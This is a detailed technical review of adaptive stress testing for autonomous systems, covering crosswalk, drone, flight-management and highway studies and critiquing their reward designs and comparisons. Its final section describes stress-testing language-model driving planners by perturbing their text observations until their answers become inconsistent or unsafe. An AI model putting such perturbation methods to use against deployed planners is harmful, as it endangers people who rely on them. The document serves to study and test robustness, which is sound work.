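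In return, the simulator has to expose its state. The control program can stay closed, but the network needs the positions of the car and the pedestrians as input. That input omits the time left in the run and the estimate from earlier steps that the car's tracker uses to smooth its readings, though both affect the outcome. The loss is probably small here, since the tracker gives a new position reading 85 percent of the weight.

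### A stand-in for likelihood

The rewards at the end of a run are the ones given earlier: zero for a collision and a penalty of at least 10,000 without one. At every other step the reward is

−log(1 + M)

where M is the *Mahalanobis distance* between the chosen disturbances and their means. When the disturbances are independent, as they are here, M is easy to compute. Divide each disturbance's distance from its mean by its standard deviation, square the results, add them up and take the square root. A step with one disturbance at two standard deviations, another at one and the rest at zero has M = √(4 + 1) = 2.24.

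Koren and colleagues describe M as a proxy for the probability of the disturbances. For a bell curve, the log of the density is a constant minus M²/2, so the penalty for each step should be M²/2. The penalty they used behaves very differently. The table compares three ways of spreading out the same total disturbance. It also includes a penalty of plain M, which appears in the 2020 formulation paper's version of the crosswalk example.

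| Disturbances | Cost log(1 + M) | Cost M | Bell-curve cost M²/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 steps at M = 0.1 | 9.53 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 steps at M = 1 | 6.93 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 step at M = 10 | 2.40 | 10 | 50 |

The reward in the crosswalk study ranks the three in the opposite order to their probabilities under the bell curve. One jolt gets a higher reward than ten moderate disturbances, although the ten are e⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, times as likely.

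Rescaling can't make the crosswalk penalty match the bell-curve penalty. Going from M = 1 to M = 10 multiplies the bell-curve penalty by 100 and the crosswalk penalty by 3.5, and multiplying either penalty by a constant doesn't change those ratios. The crosswalk reward also isn't the log-likelihood under some other disturbance model, because that model would need a density proportional to 1/(1 + M), and the area under that curve is infinite.

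The logarithm helps when an untrained network chooses wild disturbances. A step at M = 1,000 subtracts only 6.9 points from the reward, compared with 500,000 under the bell curve, so the penalty of 10,000 is always large enough to rank a collision above a safe run. But the path with the highest reward is no longer the most likely failure.

The network's discount factor of 0.99 also changes which path is best, because it reduces the penalty for late disturbances more than for early ones. It also reduces the penalty for not colliding, to about 3,700 after 100 steps, but that is still large enough for paths that end in a collision to score highest.

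### The comparison with tree search

Koren and colleagues measured computing effort by the number of calls to the simulator's Step function. For the tree search, they counted the calls up to the first collision in a rollout, averaged this over 100 searches, and multiplied the average by 100. They describe the product as the number of calls needed to have confidence in the result. They didn't multiply the network's count. The table gives the tree search counts both as published and for a single search.

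| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search, published calls | 491 million | 1.85 million | 1,610 million |
| Tree search, calls for one search | 4.91 million | 18,500 | 16.1 million |
| Network, calls | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Tree search, reward | −131 | −38 | −161 |
| Tree search, reward without sensor noise | −71 | −15 | −104 |
| Network, reward | −62 | −1.7 | −52 |

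Koren and colleagues conclude that the network needed less than 1 percent as many calls as tree search. Their published counts give 0.16 percent in scenario 1 and 0.06 percent in scenario 3, but 43 percent in scenario 2.

For a single search, however, the network needs about a sixth as many calls in scenario 1 and a sixteenth as many in scenario 3, but 43 times as many in scenario 2. The scenario 2 result is to be expected when the pedestrian's ordinary walk already leads to a collision, because random disturbances find the failure quickly, while training a network takes 200 batches regardless.

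The counts also stop at different points. The tree search count ends at the first collision, however unlikely, while the network's count runs until training has converged on a good one. This difference favours tree search, while the multiplication by 100 favours the network. Correcting for both would require rerunning the experiment.

Lee and colleagues gave each aircraft encounter a single tree search of 2,000 runs, but Koren and colleagues must also have used a different search procedure. They list 2,000 iterations and 100 steps, which would allow a single search at most 200,000 calls, but searches in scenario 1 averaged 4.91 million. They mention that the algorithm commits to its actions only later, so it probably ran a new search for each time step.

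The network found paths with better rewards in all three scenarios. Koren and colleagues take this to mean that its failures are more likely, but the reward is only a stand-in for likelihood. In scenario 1, the network's score of −62 could come from 100 steps at M = 0.86, which would lose 37 points under the bell curve, or from 20 steps at M = 21, which would lose about 4,500. The tree search's path, which scored −131, loses at least 366, so the scores alone don't show which path is more likely. They nearly do in scenario 2, where the network's path loses at most about 10 points and the tree search's loses at least about 11.

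### Leftover noise and linked pedestrians

Most of the tree search's deficit in scenario 1 comes from sensor errors that didn't help cause the collision. On the best path, every unneeded error is zero. The network can achieve this by centring the curve on zero and narrowing it, but a searcher that picks seeds gets small errors only when a seed happens to draw them. If the seeds draw from the disturbance model, only about one in 25,000 puts all four sensor errors within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and the searcher needs such a seed at nearly every step. With two pedestrians, and so eight errors, the fraction falls to one in 600 million.

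Koren and colleagues describe the leftover errors as very small numbers that add up over a long run, but the errors are small only in metres, not relative to their standard deviations. Removing them improves the score in scenario 1 by 60 points over at most 100 steps, which requires an average Mahalanobis distance of at least 0.8 from noise alone. The scores without noise are only a reference, because Koren and colleagues recalculated the reward as if the errors had been zero, apparently without rerunning the simulation. With accurate readings, the car might have braked in time.

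In scenario 3, tree search still scores 52 points lower than the network after this correction. One seed sets the movements of both pedestrians, so tree search can't keep a useful movement for one while leaving the other undisturbed. The car hits only the second pedestrian. In the network's path, the first pedestrian turns slightly at the start and then walks on almost undisturbed. In tree search's path, the first pedestrian holds course for a while and then accelerates hard towards the far side, which loses points at every step.

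The results don't show how much of the improvement is due to deep learning, because the experiment changed two things at once. The tree search used seeds without access to the state, while the network set the disturbances directly and received everyone's positions. The leftover noise and the linked pedestrians both come from the seeds, so a tree search that chose the twelve numbers itself might have avoided them.

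### Whose fault the collision was

Only the collision in scenario 2 exposes a fault in the car. The control program does not respond to a pedestrian approaching the curb, so the car has little time to brake once the pedestrian is in the road. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's sensing range beyond the curb. They blame the pedestrian for the collisions in scenarios 1 and 3.

The search worked as specified, because the testers had defined failure as any collision, and the most likely collision is often one in which the pedestrian turns towards the car. Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility.

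Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, took such a definition from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules under which no collisions happen if everyone follows them. The rules specify a safe distance in each direction. When two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways, each has to respond properly, for example by braking hard enough. With the constants that Corso and colleagues chose, a car travelling at speed v towards someone who isn't moving along the road needs a distance of

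v² / (2 × 0.7g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 25 miles per hour this is 9.1 metres. If a pedestrian gets closer than that in front of the car, every step in which the car brakes at less than 0.7g counts as improper. A collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps in the run exceeds a threshold.

Corso and colleagues trained one network with the ordinary reward and another with the new definition of failure, then sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in the most common kind of collision. In one example, it slows down and a pedestrian walks into its side. With the new definition, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors keep the car from stopping when a pedestrian walks out in front of it.

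The share of improper steps is a crude measure of blame because it depends on the length of the run. A car that drives properly for 36 steps and then fails to brake for the last four has a share of only 10 percent, though the collision may be entirely its fault. The printed reward also has a misplaced sign. It penalises a safe run more heavily when the car behaved more improperly, although it was meant to steer the search towards such behaviour.

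In another experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues left the definition of failure alone and rewarded failures for being different from those already found. They measured difference as the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. The searches used Monte Carlo tree search and returned 25 failures each:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for difference |
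| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian gets too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

All 25 failures under the ordinary reward were nearly the same. The leading car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

Narrowing the definition of failure doesn't change the formulation, since the search still looks for the most likely path among those that count as failures. Rewarding failures for being different changes which one ranks highest and makes each failure's reward depend on what the search has already found.

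Neither change alters the pedestrian model, which is part of the problem. Real people rarely walk into a stopped car, but this disturbance model treats doing so as just as likely as making the same movements on an empty road. If the model made pedestrians keep away from cars, such collisions would be less likely under it, and the search would return fewer of them. That may be the better fix for a tester who has data on how people walk. Excluding every collision that is someone else's fault also has a drawback, because a good driver avoids some of those.

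### Small drones

The Federal Aviation Administration is also developing ACAS sXu, a collision avoidance system for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. In January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues presented *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, which tested a prototype with deep reinforcement learning. They counted a small near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. That zone has less than a six-hundredth of the volume of the one used for large aircraft, so it is much harder to hit by chance. They trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO, and found that it performed significantly better than Monte Carlo tree search.

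*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a set of slides by Lipkis and Agogino (May 2023), describes the design of the tests on ACAS sXu. As with ACAS X, the system under test was a binary, and the disturbances were the pilots' commands for turning, climbing and accelerating. This time the searcher set those commands directly. The simulated drones could accelerate at up to 0.5 g, and their pilots followed every advisory after one second, compared with five seconds in the tests on large aircraft.

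The reward in the slides avoids the problem with the crosswalk reward. Each step earns the actual log-likelihood of the disturbances plus points for getting closer to failure, and reaching a failure earns a fixed bonus. As with the random walker, the points for progress don't change which failure ranks highest.

The trained policy caused a failure 97 percent of the time. The network chooses the pilots' commands, so this figure shows how reliably it can bring two drones together, not how often they would meet in ordinary flight. It also can't be compared with the 18 near mid-air collisions that tree search found in 100 encounters for ACAS X, because those encounters involved different aircraft, pilots and starting positions.

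Unlike a search tree, a trained policy can be reused from different starting positions. Lee and colleagues had to run a new search for each of 100 aircraft encounters, because a list of seeds that causes a failure from one starting position is no use from another. In the paper that goes with the slides, Lipkis and Agogino train the network from random starting positions, so it learns the most likely failure from each. They tried this on a simple model of an aircraft that drifts in gusty wind while approaching a runway and fails if it lands too far to either side. One policy learned both kinds of failure, pushing the aircraft left from some starting positions and right from others. From any one position, though, it returns only the more likely one.

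This example was simple enough to check against an exact answer. The true probability of failure is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, so random simulation would take about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure. Lipkis and Agogino trained the policy on 25,000 runs, then made ten million more with disturbances drawn around its choices, weighting each failure to correct for how much more often they had made it happen. They estimated the probability at 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. They warn that a policy that hasn't finished learning leads to estimates that are too low, which would make the system look safer than it is.

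The aircraft in that example does nothing to stay on course, so there is no design fault to find. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) describes a drone whose control program contains a deliberate mistake. The drone has to hover near the centre of a square while random noise pushes it around. The program corrects whichever of the coordinates x and y is further from zero, and is meant to do nothing when the drone is already close to the centre. But it tests for closeness by checking whether the difference between |x| and |y| is small, when a sensible test would use their sum. The difference is small all along both diagonals, so a drone on a diagonal gets no correction however far out it drifts. Checking one coordinate at a time wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake. A network that could see the drone's position but not the code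 was trained with PPO for about 10,000 runs, and learned to push the drone out along the diagonals. Ten million random runs produced no failures.

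## A flight management system judged only at the end of a run

The simulators in the aircraft, crosswalk and drone tests could report after every step whether the system had failed, but some software produces no output to check until it has its complete input. One example is the trajectory predictor in an airliner's flight management system, the onboard computer that plans the route and guides the autopilot. The predictor takes a whole flight plan, with the expected winds, and returns one detailed path, which is always the same for the same plan.

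*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tests the trajectory predictor of a commercial flight management system still in development. An earlier study tested trajectory planning with a full flight management system on a simulated aircraft, adding sensor noise during the flight, so it had the usual time steps. Testing the predictor alone provides no time steps because no flight is simulated.

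### Waypoints as steps

Moss and colleagues kept the step-by-step formulation by treating each waypoint as a step. The searcher picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the next waypoint and the wind there. The simulator adds these to the flight plan and records their likelihood. It calls the predictor only when the plan is complete, after 12 waypoints.

Calling the predictor on each partial plan would have kept the usual formulation, but Moss and colleagues judged that this was unnecessary and would take too much computation. Each call would also test a different plan, because the predictor computes its path from the whole list.

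All flights start in San Francisco and end in Los Angeles. The simulator draws four numbers per waypoint from independent bell curves:

| Quantity | Mean | Spread | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction from the previous waypoint | 180° | 45° | Expert judgement |
| Distance from the previous waypoint | 50 nautical miles | 30 nautical miles | Expert judgement |
| Wind direction | −88.5° | 39.5° | Weather observations |
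| Wind speed | 66.8 knots | 24.4 knots | Weather observations |

The paper lists the spreads in a covariance matrix, but their units suggest that they are standard deviations, and the calculations below use them as such. About 5 percent of waypoints would then have a negative distance, so 44 percent of plans would contain at least one. Moss and colleagues don't say how the simulator handles negative distances, which matters because many of the failures involve very short distances.

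### Checking the length of a turn

The predicted path consists of straight segments and circular turns. For each turn, the output includes an arc length, which should equal the turn's angle times its radius. Moss and colleagues count a failure when the two differ by more than 10 feet anywhere on the path. The check works without the correct path because it only compares parts of the output with each other.

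The formula printed in the paper for the angle adds a full circle to every right turn, which would make ordinary turns fail. Most plans passed, so the program must have used a different formula.

The miss distance is

d = 100 × log(10 / largest error in feet)

so it is positive for a safe path, zero at the threshold and negative for a failure. An error of 2 inches gives about 407, and an error of 3 nautical miles gives −751. In his thesis, Moss describes three other failures that the group tried and dropped as inadequate: a kink where a straight segment meets a turn, a gap between consecutive segments, and a mismatch in their directions.

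### Rewarding severe failures

The modified reward has three cases, where p is the likelihood of the whole flight plan:

- (log p − d) × 100 if the plan is complete and the path fails;
- log p − d if the plan is complete and the path is safe;
- 0 at every earlier step.

Adding the log-likelihood at the end instead of step by step does not change the return, because there is no discount. The ranking does change, because a failure's reward now includes its miss distance d, whereas the standard reward gives every failure the same bonus. Since d is negative for a failure, subtracting it increases the reward, and a bigger error increases it more.

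To see the effect, take an average random plan, which has a log-likelihood of about −237 in the units above. The table compares the standard reward, with a bonus of zero, to the modified one:

| Path | Largest error | log p | Standard | Modified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 2 inches | −237 | −644 | −644 |
| Mild failure | 50 feet | −237 | −237 | −7,600 |
| Severe failure | 3 nautical miles | −237 | −237 | 51,400 |
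| Worse but less likely failure | 6 nautical miles | −257 | −257 | 56,300 |

The mild failure scores far below the safe path. Its error adds only 161 points, which leaves log p − d negative, so the bonus of multiplying by 100 lowers the score. For an average plan, the error must exceed about 100 feet before a failure scores higher than a typical safe path, so the search steers away from small failures, even though errors count as failures from 10 feet.

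That 100-foot limit also depends on the units. Every plan contains the same 48 numbers, so if the simulator measured angles in radians, log p would rise by 97 for every plan and the limit would drop to about 38 feet. Adding a fixed bonus for failure instead of multiplying would avoid both problems.

Among failures, severity affects the return much more than likelihood does. Doubling the error adds 69 points, as much as making the plan 10³⁰ times as likely. The last failure in the table has the highest return, although its plan is almost 500 million times less likely than the one above it. Moss and colleagues chose the factor of 100 in the miss distance so that the log-likelihood would not dominate. This factor makes the two terms similar in size, but a search depends on how much each term varies. Among random plans, log p has a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the miss distance has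 one of about 65. So the path with the highest return is close to the worst failure the search can reach, rather than the most likely one.

Moss and colleagues say that this reward may not suit every problem. A designer might well prefer to find the worst failure, but "most likely failure" would then be the wrong name for the result.

### Changes to the tree search

The search is the Monte Carlo tree search with progressive widening from the aircraft study, with three changes:

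- It calls the predictor only at the end of a rollout. Calling it after each of the 12 waypoints would take 60,000 calls for 5,000 runs instead of 5,000.
- It stores the waypoint that each seed produces and looks it up on later visits. This saves some work in the simulator but no calls to the predictor.
- Halfway through a rollout, it inserts the best seed found so far instead of a random one. A run still takes one call, but the search may need fewer runs to find a failure.

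The software manual, POMDPStressTesting.jl's *Library/Interface*, also allows the best seed to go in at the start of the rollout.

Reusing a seed works better here than in the aircraft encounters, because the bell curves are the same at every step. A seed that puts a waypoint very close to the previous one will do so anywhere in any flight plan. If a short leg is most of what it takes to cause a failure, the search can reuse that seed in many different plans.

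The factor of 100 has a similar effect on the averages that guide the tree. One failure like the severe one in the table raises a seed's average over 100 runs by about 520 points. The exploration bonus never exceeds about 30, because Moss and colleagues set its constant to 10, so it does little to steer the search elsewhere after a severe failure is found.

### The experiment

Moss and colleagues tested four methods, allowing each 5,000 calls to the predictor. One sampled real routes from a navigational database, which is where the developers normally look for failures. Another was plain Monte Carlo simulation using the bell curves above.

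The *cross-entropy method* chooses a complete flight plan at once. It draws a batch of plans from a proposal distribution, keeps the best ones, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. Moss and colleagues started it with much shorter distances between waypoints, averaging 1 nautical mile, to encourage failures.

| Method | Failures | First failure at run | Mean miss distance | Lowest miss distance | Likelihood of failures relative to Monte Carlo |
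| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database routes | 0 | none | 560 | 411 | none |
| Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 | 407 | −1,128 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 24 | 249 | 626 | −1,077 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 | −923 | −1,148 | 13.1 |

Tree search made the predictor fail in 88 percent of runs, compared with 0.1 percent for Monte Carlo. The two behaved alike for roughly the first 500 runs, which Moss and colleagues take as a sign that the miss distance is a noisy guide. After that, tree search caused a failure in well over 90 percent of runs.

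The tree search found fewer distinct failures than the count of 4,394 suggests. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some of them differ only slightly. If the safe runs of the tree search resembled those of Monte Carlo, as the published plots suggest, its failures had an average miss distance of about −1,100 and were tightly bunched around that value. The time to the first failure is a more useful comparison, but each method was tried only once, so a first failure at run 61 instead of 128 could easily be luck.

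The paper defines the last column as a ratio of log-likelihoods, which can't be right. These logs are negative, so a ratio above one would mean the failure was *less* likely, and no plausible pair of logs gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹. The numbers make sense as ratios of the likelihoods themselves, in which case the failures from tree search were typically 13 times as likely as those from random simulation.

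A thirteenfold increase in likelihood is a gain of only 2.6 points of log-likelihood, about half of the ordinary variation between random plans. A much larger gain should be possible. A random plan loses about 24 points because its 48 numbers all stray from their means. One leg of zero length subtracts only 1.4 points, and a 45-degree change from the mean direction subtracts half a point. If a short leg and a few turns are enough for a failure, some failing plan should be more than a hundred million times as likely as a typical random one. But this reward did little to guide the search toward such a plan.

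### What the engineers received

Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. Moss adds in his thesis that duplicates don't always cause a failure, and that the arrangement of the surrounding waypoints matters. Only tree search found failures in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one example they are 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn runs about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

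This tells a developer more than "reject duplicate waypoints" would. A check for exact duplicates would miss the pair 486 feet apart.

The group gave the engineers a set of failing flight plans as input files they could replay through the predictor. *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021) reports that the developers were using the method to look for problems alongside the requirements-based tests needed for certification. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports a fix.

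It is also unclear how much these failures matter in flight. The example happens about 150 nautical miles west of San Francisco, on a flight to Los Angeles, so a plan that is likely under these bell curves isn't necessarily one an airline would file. The 5,000 database routes produced no failures, and their largest error was about 2 inches. Moss and colleagues say that judging the effect would require running each failing plan through the full flight management system, with its guidance and a simulated aircraft.

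### Building the input in sequence or all at once

According to a survey by Corso and colleagues, an optimiser that chooses all the disturbances at once suits simulators that hide their state, because it needs only a score for the complete run. But the space of complete runs grows exponentially with their length. The survey says planning and reinforcement learning can do better when the state is available and helps to find failures.

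By that standard, the trajectory predictor is better suited to an optimiser, because after choosing six waypoints the search still has no information about how the predictor will handle them.

Building a test in pieces can also save computing time when a simulator can resume partway through a run. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, tested a self-driving car by changing its surroundings little by little. A change makes no difference until the car can observe it, so the method rolls the simulation back to that moment and reruns only the rest. The predictor doesn't allow this saving, because changing even the last waypoint requires a full call.

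The tree's only remaining advantage is that it can share results between plans that begin the same way. This helps if the early waypoints largely decide whether a plan fails. If the cause is a short leg that could come anywhere in the plan, grouping plans by their first waypoint is no better than grouping them by their last.

The experiment seems to contradict this, since tree search produced 183 times as many failures as the cross-entropy method. But the methods differed in more than the order in which they chose waypoints, because only tree search reused its best seed halfway through a run. Moss and colleagues credit this reuse with speeding up the search, but they didn't test tree search without it or random simulation with it. An optimiser could do the same by keeping the best plan and changing one waypoint at a time.

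The cross-entropy method was also a weak baseline. Its average miss distance was 626, compared with 407 for random plans, so on average it ended further from failure than a search with no optimisation. Moss and colleagues say it got stuck in a local minimum. One possible reason is that a single bell curve is a poor fit for plans that each have a short leg in a different place.

The flight experiment used the standard method, but Moss's thesis shows that stronger versions exist. He compared them on an artificial function with many local minima, allowing 100 evaluations from a starting point far from the best value. On average, the standard method ended 139 units from the best point. A version that also used a statistical model of the function, quick to compute and fitted to its earlier results, ended 18 units away.

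*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) combines the two approaches. The method divides an input signal, such as a car's throttle and brake, into consecutive time segments. Tree search chooses a range of values for each segment, for example the lower half of the throttle's range. A standard optimiser then replaces the random rollout, searching for the best complete signal within those ranges. Each node keeps the best result found below it instead of the average. Zhang and colleagues report improvements on automotive benchmarks, especially in finding rare failures.

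Their method scores only complete inputs, so it could in principle run on a trajectory predictor. But it searches for any failure, so a tester who wanted a likely one would have to add likelihood to the score.

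## Searching when no probability model of the disturbances exists

Every search so far has relied on a disturbance model, even when part of it was guesswork, as with the waypoints of the flight plans. Without one, the simulator can't output the likelihood of a disturbance, which the searcher needs to compute the standard reward. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2021) addresses this problem for a self-driving car on a simulated highway by replacing the likelihood with human judgements of which situations are dangerous.

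### Eight drivers who react to each other

The searcher in this study controls the eight cars nearest the tested car. At each step, it assigns each car one of five actions: change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, accelerate, brake or carry on. That makes 5⁸ = 390,625 possible combinations per step.

In the crosswalk study, the penalty for a disturbance depended on its distance from the mean. A lane change has no mean, so the tester would need actual probabilities. If the eight drivers acted independently, 32 numbers would be enough for each traffic situation, four per driver. But drivers react to each other, so in the worst case the tester would need a separate probability for nearly every combination of their actions.

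Ignoring the dependence can cause large errors. Suppose one driver follows another, each brakes in 1 percent of steps, and the follower brakes in 90 percent of the steps in which the leader does. Both then brake in 0.9 percent of steps. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.01 percent, which is 90 times too low, so the search would treat an ordinary chain of braking cars as a rare event and avoid it.

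Giving every combination the same probability doesn't help either. Each step would then carry a penalty of log 390,625, or about 12.9 points, whatever the cars did, so the "most likely" failure would be the one reached in the fewest steps.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot. They proposed showing people what the robot does in its *critical states*, the few situations in which it matters a great deal which action it takes. A state s is critical if

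(highest Q(s, a) over all actions a) − (average Q(s, a) over all actions a) > t

where t is a threshold. Here Q(s, a) is the return that the robot's own controller expects after action a. (In the tree search, Q was the searcher's average return.)

Du and Driggs-Campbell tried the left-hand side of this formula as a reward, but they argue that it doesn't measure danger. Their two counterexamples are a car boxed in at a safe distance and a car about to crash. The values below are invented:

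| Situation | Best action | Average of five actions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Safe gap ahead, cars on both sides | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Collision unavoidable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The boxed-in car gets a high score because four of its five actions would cause a crash, although it is safe if it keeps its speed. The car about to crash gets the same score as the one on an empty road, because neither car's choice of action changes the outcome. The formula also depends on the controller's own estimates, which may be wrong in just the situations a tester cares about.

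### From human labels to a score

Du and Driggs-Campbell therefore asked people which states were dangerous. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect runs from random simulation and from a search with a simpler reward, which reaches more dangerous states.
2. Cut the runs into single states and have people label each one as dangerous or not.
3. Select equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and train a neural network to predict the labels.
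4. During the search, pass each new state through the network several times. Record the mean μ and variance σ² of the predicted probability of danger.

For each state, the network receives the tested car's action, the actions of the eight surrounding cars, and the positions and speeds of the five nearest cars. It is a Bayesian neural network, so its weights are random and its predictions vary from one pass to the next. A large variance suggests that the prediction is uncertain.

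The title mentions domain experts, but Du and Driggs-Campbell say only that humans provided the labels. They don't say how many people did the labeling or what they knew about driving.

### The old reward and the new one

The table shows the general reward from the 2020 formulation paper beside the new one:

| | Standard reward | Reward from human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The run reaches a failure | 0 | 0 |
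| Time runs out without a failure | −α − β f(s) | −∞ |
| Any other step | −g(a) − η h(s) | (1 − σ²) β μ + σ² h(s) |

In the new reward, β sets the weight of the danger score, and h(s) is based on the distance to the next car ahead in the same lane. As printed, the formula adds this distance, which would reward the searcher for keeping the cars apart, so the program presumably used the negative of the distance or something similar.

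The variance is meant to shift weight from the danger score to the distance when the network is unsure, but it can shift at most a quarter of the weight, because the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is large for a probability, the danger score keeps 96 percent of its weight.

The bigger change is in the sign of the per-step term. With discrete disturbances, this term is never positive in the standard reward, and it is more negative for less likely steps. In the new reward, it is positive for every step that looks dangerous. When the network is confident, the return of a failing run is about β times the number of dangerous states in it. A crash after five dangerous steps has a return of about 5β, while a crash after 40 steps, 13 of them dangerous, has a return of about 13β. This steers the search toward long runs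 with many close calls before the collision. The walker had the same problem when the reward included a bonus for waiting near the edge, but the likelihood term still limited how many pauses were worth taking at a given bonus. Here, only the time limit restricts how many dangerous steps are worth adding.

### Results on the highway

The test used HighwayEnv, the simulator from the intersection example, with 40 cars on a straight three-lane road. The system under test was a neural network trained to drive fast without colliding. Du and Driggs-Campbell used Monte Carlo tree search with three rewards: the new one, the distance alone, and the difference in Q-values.

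They judged the failures by the share of states that broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Corso and colleagues had used to assign blame at the crosswalk. From one starting position, the median share rose from 21 percent with the distance reward to 32 percent with the new reward. From another, the distribution of shares had several peaks, which also moved upwards. The Q-value reward improved only slightly on the distance reward.

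This test is fair in one respect, because the rules mostly concern safe distances, which should favour the distance reward. People also labelled more states as dangerous in the failures found with the new reward. This is weaker evidence, because the search was maximizing a prediction of these labels, but it suggests that the network had learned something about what people consider dangerous.

The failures differ more in severity than in type. In the example found with the distance reward, the tested car follows too closely at high speed and makes an unsafe lane change. With the Q-value reward, it makes three unsafe lane changes, two of which force another driver to brake abruptly. With the new reward, it both follows too closely and cuts other drivers off, at higher speeds and with smaller gaps. Each of these behaviors also appeared under one of the simpler rewards. But with only one example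 per reward, one reward might still find a kind of failure that the others miss.

The results also don't show that the new reward finds failures faster, because Du and Driggs-Campbell compared the content of the failures, not the number of runs needed to find them. They didn't test a reward with even a rough likelihood term, so the experiment can't show what the search lost by leaving it out.

### Relevant failures or likely ones

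The new search still returns a path that ends in failure, but not the most likely one. The path's score gives no upper bound on the probability of any other failure, and a tester can't use the score to decide which of two failures to fix first.

One argument for accepting this loss is that a likelihood is only as accurate as the disturbance model behind it. The crosswalk model ignored how pedestrians behave around cars. A made-up model of eight interacting drivers could be worse, and its precise scores would hide how little anyone knew. Most people can recognize a dangerous traffic situation, but few could estimate the probability that three particular cars will brake while a fourth changes lanes.

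The standard method also doesn't guarantee useful failures, as Corso and colleagues found in the crosswalk scenario. If the tested car tailgates for a third of a run, an engineer has a lot to fix, whatever the run's probability.

The argument against using danger labels in place of likelihood is that the labellers judged whether a situation was dangerous, not whether it could plausibly happen. The searcher controls eight cars and is not penalised for making all of them behave absurdly, so it can create dangerous situations that would almost never occur in real traffic. Avoiding such situations was the original reason for preferring likely failures. Asking people how plausible each manoeuvre looked would have been closer to replacing the likelihood.

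The labels also depend on who gives them. Huang and colleagues note that people may disagree about which states are critical. Participants in their study agreed about six positions in the video game Pong, but a gap between cars that worries one driver may seem normal to another.

A disturbance model may also be easier to build than it seems. A tester could predict the first driver's action from the traffic situation, then the second driver's from the situation and the first driver's action, and so on. That takes eight predictions with five possible outcomes each, instead of a table with 390,625 entries, though it still needs recordings of real traffic. For sensor noise, *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* proposes learning the distribution from data before searching for likely failures. Testers can also base a noise model on a requirement, as in the 2026 study of a commercial truck planner.

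### Penalties for violent driving

Hand-set penalties can partly replace the likelihood. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) simulates traffic on Hong Kong streets. Its tree search controls one vehicle and tries to make it collide, while the others follow a standard driver model. The reward includes penalties for hard acceleration, sharp turns, leaving the centre of the lane and leaving too little time to avoid a collision.

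With the penalties, 85 percent of searches ended in a collision, compared with 75.6 percent without them. The penalties also shifted the search from choosing dangerous manoeuvres almost equally often to mostly choosing hard braking, which Li and colleagues consider closer to how real collisions happen.

Such penalties amount to an informal disturbance model. Subtracting a penalty C for an action has the same effect as giving that action a probability proportional to e^(−C), apart from a scaling factor that may vary with the state. A manoeuvre whose penalty is 3 points larger is treated as about 20 times less likely. The researchers chose the weights behind these ratios rather than fitting them to data, so a tester would have to compare the ratios with recorded driving before calling the result a likely failure.

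### Language models as planners

Some researchers use a language model as a driving planner. At each step, a program describes the traffic in words and the model outputs an action, such as "decelerate". Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive stress testing to such planners in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*.

The search freezes the traffic at one moment and changes its description step by step. It can remove the positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes, add noise to the numbers, shuffle the details, remove the worked examples, or ask for a cautious or an aggressive driving style. If at least one of those four types of sensor reading must remain, there are 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible settings.

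At each setting, the planner answers five times, and the search scores how undesirable the answers are. One score is the entropy of the chosen actions, which measures disagreement. It is 0 if all five answers are the same, about 0.42 if they split three to two, and 1 if all five differ. A planner that chose to steer into another car all five times would also score 0, so Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a score based on how good the actions are for driving.

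The reward for each change is the increase in this score, so the total depends only on the score of the final setting, just as the walker's total reward for progress depends only on where it ends. The reward has no likelihood term, so losing three types of reading brings no larger penalty than losing one. Only the list of permitted changes keeps the settings plausible. Chakraborty and colleagues chose these changes to resemble real sensor failures and ordinary differences in wording.

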